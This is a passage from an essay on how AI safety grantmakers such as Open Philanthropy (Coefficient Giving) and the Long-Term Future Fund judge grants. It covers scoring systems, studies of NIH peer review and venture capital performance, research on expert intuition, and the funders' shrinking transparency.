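Green-Lowe wanted funders to adopt written scoring systems. He had spent five years running competitions for homelessness funding, in which a programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised and up to three for enrolling its clients in health insurance. Independent judges scored the criteria that could not be counted, and applicants could see why they had won or lost. The rejection email he received from Open Philanthropy contained no scores and did not define the "political aptitudes" that the funder doubted. Open Philanthropy had published six criteria for AI governance grants, but he could match only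 three of them to the email. He estimated that about half a percent of its spending on AI governance grants, or at least $600,000 a year, would pay for full-time staff to write proper criteria.

One grantmaker told Green-Lowe that advocates scored on the number of meetings they held with congressional staff would arrange more meetings, including useless ones. Green-Lowe answered that funders could also score the quality of the meetings, and could overrule a misleading total if they explained why. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund doubted that any well-functioning fund used formal criteria, though Green-Lowe had found several foundations that did. Habryka gave a more practical explanation for the shortage of experts, saying that few competent people want to make grants full-time and that it takes as long to assess a part-timer's judgment as a full-timer's.

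Some of Green-Lowe's proposal would not transfer well to AI policy. Points for apartments work because anyone can count apartments and nearly everyone agrees that homeless people need them. An AI policy group would earn points for reports, meetings and amendments to bills, but people disagree about how valuable those are. Someone from a traditional foundation might run a fairer competition and still be no better at judging which policies reduce the risk.

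A scoring system would leave a more useful record. If a funder had marked each applicant in 2019 separately for experience, strategy and cost, somebody could now check which marks predicted success. The Long-Term Future Fund had a simple version of this. Its managers scored applications from −5 to +5 and funded those whose average was above a threshold, which was once between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. Comparing the scores with the results, for both rejected and funded applicants, would show how well the managers judged applications, but nobody appears to have published that comparison.

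Coefficient Giving still hires people with little experience. Muehlhauser said that its generalist roles often suit recent graduates, and named four colleagues hired early in their careers who had directed large sums and contributed to strategy within 18 months. This shows that the organisation trusted them, but it doesn't show how well they chose grants. He expected a new AI grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, as much as the whole OpenAI grant. More than 1,500 people applied in that hiring round, according to a rejection email that one of them posted.

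In the same discussion, the blogger Scott Alexander compared Coefficient Giving with the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recruits people, sometimes including him, for a month or two to give away millions of dollars using common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it doesn't, the Survival and Flourishing Fund should stop. Muehlhauser replied that his organisation already funds many of the same groups, sometimes has private information that makes it doubtful about the others, and has staff who increasingly spend their time designing new projects and finding people to run them. Another commenter, Aaron Scher, wanted much more evidence that creating projects this way works.

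Comparing the two funders' past judgments could test Muehlhauser's claim about experience, because both assess some of the same organisations. Coefficient Giving has far more time and private information for this. If the extra work improves decisions, Coefficient Giving should usually have been right where the two disagreed several years ago. The comparison would have to account for the money each organisation received, but it wouldn't require new grants or a guess about the risk of a catastrophe.

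### Funders with more data

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) knows far more about the results of its choices. Panels of scientists score each proposal in advance, and anyone can later count the papers, citations and patents. In *Big names or big ideas* (2015), the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants whose scores differed by one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average score and one worse than five sixths of the rest. The grants with worse scores led to 15% fewer citations and 19% fewer high-impact papers, even after Li and Agha adjusted for each applicant's earlier record.

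A year later, Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall reanalysed the data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016). They looked only at the roughly 103,000 funded grants that panels had placed in the best 20% of proposals. Within this group, the scores poorly predicted which grants would be more productive. The two results are compatible because panels can tell strong proposals from weaker ones to some degree but can't reliably rank the strong ones, and the NIH often has money for only the strongest. Both studies also left out rejected proposals, so neither shows how much the panels' choices improved on a lottery.

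If thousands of scientists with decades of data struggle to rank good proposals, a small team with poor data probably can't do it either. An AI safety funder may do better to reject the clearly weak or dangerous applications and spend less time ranking the rest. One commenter on Muehlhauser's post suggested choosing at random among all applicants above a certain standard. Those not chosen would also be a fair comparison group, because only chance would separate them from the funded applicants. But a lottery only helps when there are more good applicants than the funder can support, and Coefficient Giving says it often lacks strong proposals for the gaps it most wants to fill.

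Venture capital is a closer match to hits-based giving. Harris, Jenkinson, Kaplan and Stucke (2023), in *Has persistence persisted in private equity?*, found that venture firms with a successful fund tended to do well with the next one, even when the earlier fund was judged only on what investors could have known when the next was being raised. One possible explanation is that some investors are better at choosing.

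*The persistent effect of initial success* (2020), by Ramana Nanda, Sampsa Samila and Olav Sorenson, suggests a different explanation, that early success gave venture capital firms access to better deals. For each additional company that went public among a firm's first ten investments, the firm's later investments went public at a rate up to 8% higher, though the effect faded. The early successes came largely from investing in the right places at the right times, which firms did not keep doing.

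Coefficient Giving has even more of this advantage. As the largest funder in AI safety, it hears about most serious projects, and its support makes it easier for grantees to hire people and attract other donors. The number of its successful grantees could therefore keep growing even if it became no better at choosing grants.

### When experience produces skill

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about expert intuition. Kahneman had mostly studied its errors, while Klein had studied people such as fire commanders who make good decisions in seconds. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they agreed that experience produces reliable intuition only when a situation has regular patterns and a person gets enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them. Fires behave in fairly regular ways, and a commander soon sees whether a decision worked.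 People who pick individual stocks or forecast politics far ahead don't have such patterns to learn, but they can feel just as confident.

Kahneman and Klein also noted that professionals are often skilled at some parts of their job and not others, which seems likely to be true of grantmakers. Grantmakers find out within a year or two whether a new organisation hired good people and finished what it promised, and they see many such cases. Most of the predictions on which Prieto found staff to be fairly well calibrated were of this kind. But it may take a decade to learn whether a line of research will help with much more advanced AI, and by then the technology will have changed. Nobody gets direct feedback on whether a grant reduced the risk of a catastrophe.

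This gives some support to the rules of thumb about people that Cotra wanted to move beyond, because experience is most likely to help in judging people. She relied less on intuition and tried to make her reasoning good enough to withstand objections from well-informed critics on both sides. Such criticism can't replace a grant's results, but it is available much sooner.

Forecasts about AI itself provide better feedback, and Berger appears to have learned from it. He wrote in March 2026 that people who expected AGI soon had made much more accurate predictions than he had. He had half expected progress to slow each year, but it had continued. Coefficient Giving has since put Claire Zabel in charge of preparing for the possibility that very little time is left. This change of mind concerns how urgent the problem is rather than which grants work.

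### Less for outsiders to check

Open Philanthropy originally planned to be far more open. According to Cotra, it intended to publish the grants it turned down and explain why. It also published long posts about the strengths and weaknesses of its first two programme officers. In one of these, from 2015, it worried that Lewis Bollard might be too inexperienced to lead its work on farm animals. Berger now counts him among its greatest successes. Readers can see that the worry was mistaken because Open Philanthropy published it.

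The funder stopped publishing such posts, and Cotra thinks that some of the early ambitions were unrealistic in hindsight. Donors want privacy, and a political campaign doesn't want its opponents to read about its mistakes. From 2023, as AI policy became more contentious, some people also began searching the funder's publications for material to embarrass it. Cotra said the funder has to be more careful than its grantees because many projects would struggle to find money if the funder got into serious trouble.

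Even the list of grants has become less complete. Open Philanthropy's public database generally leaves out grants that it recommends to donors other than Good Ventures. Those donors supplied about 15% of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and about a fifth in 2025, when they gave more than $200 million of a total of just over $1 billion. In his 2025 letter, Berger called the database an increasingly inaccurate picture of the organisation's work and said the organisation might drop it. An outsider who tried to review Open Philanthropy's grants as Sempere reviewed the Long-Term Future Fund's could not be sure of finding them all.

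Secrecy also makes the successes harder to assess. Hazell has written that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe. He may well be right, but grantmakers can't discuss sensitive failures either, so readers can't know how many of each there were.

Some of this information could be released without much harm. Coefficient Giving could give an outside evaluator confidential access to its files on grants from two periods, along with the applications it rejected, and let the evaluator publish only the totals. The totals might include how many grants worked for the reason staff had given and how often rejected applicants succeeded anyway. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post asked for something simpler, a public account of what went wrong with the OpenAI grant.
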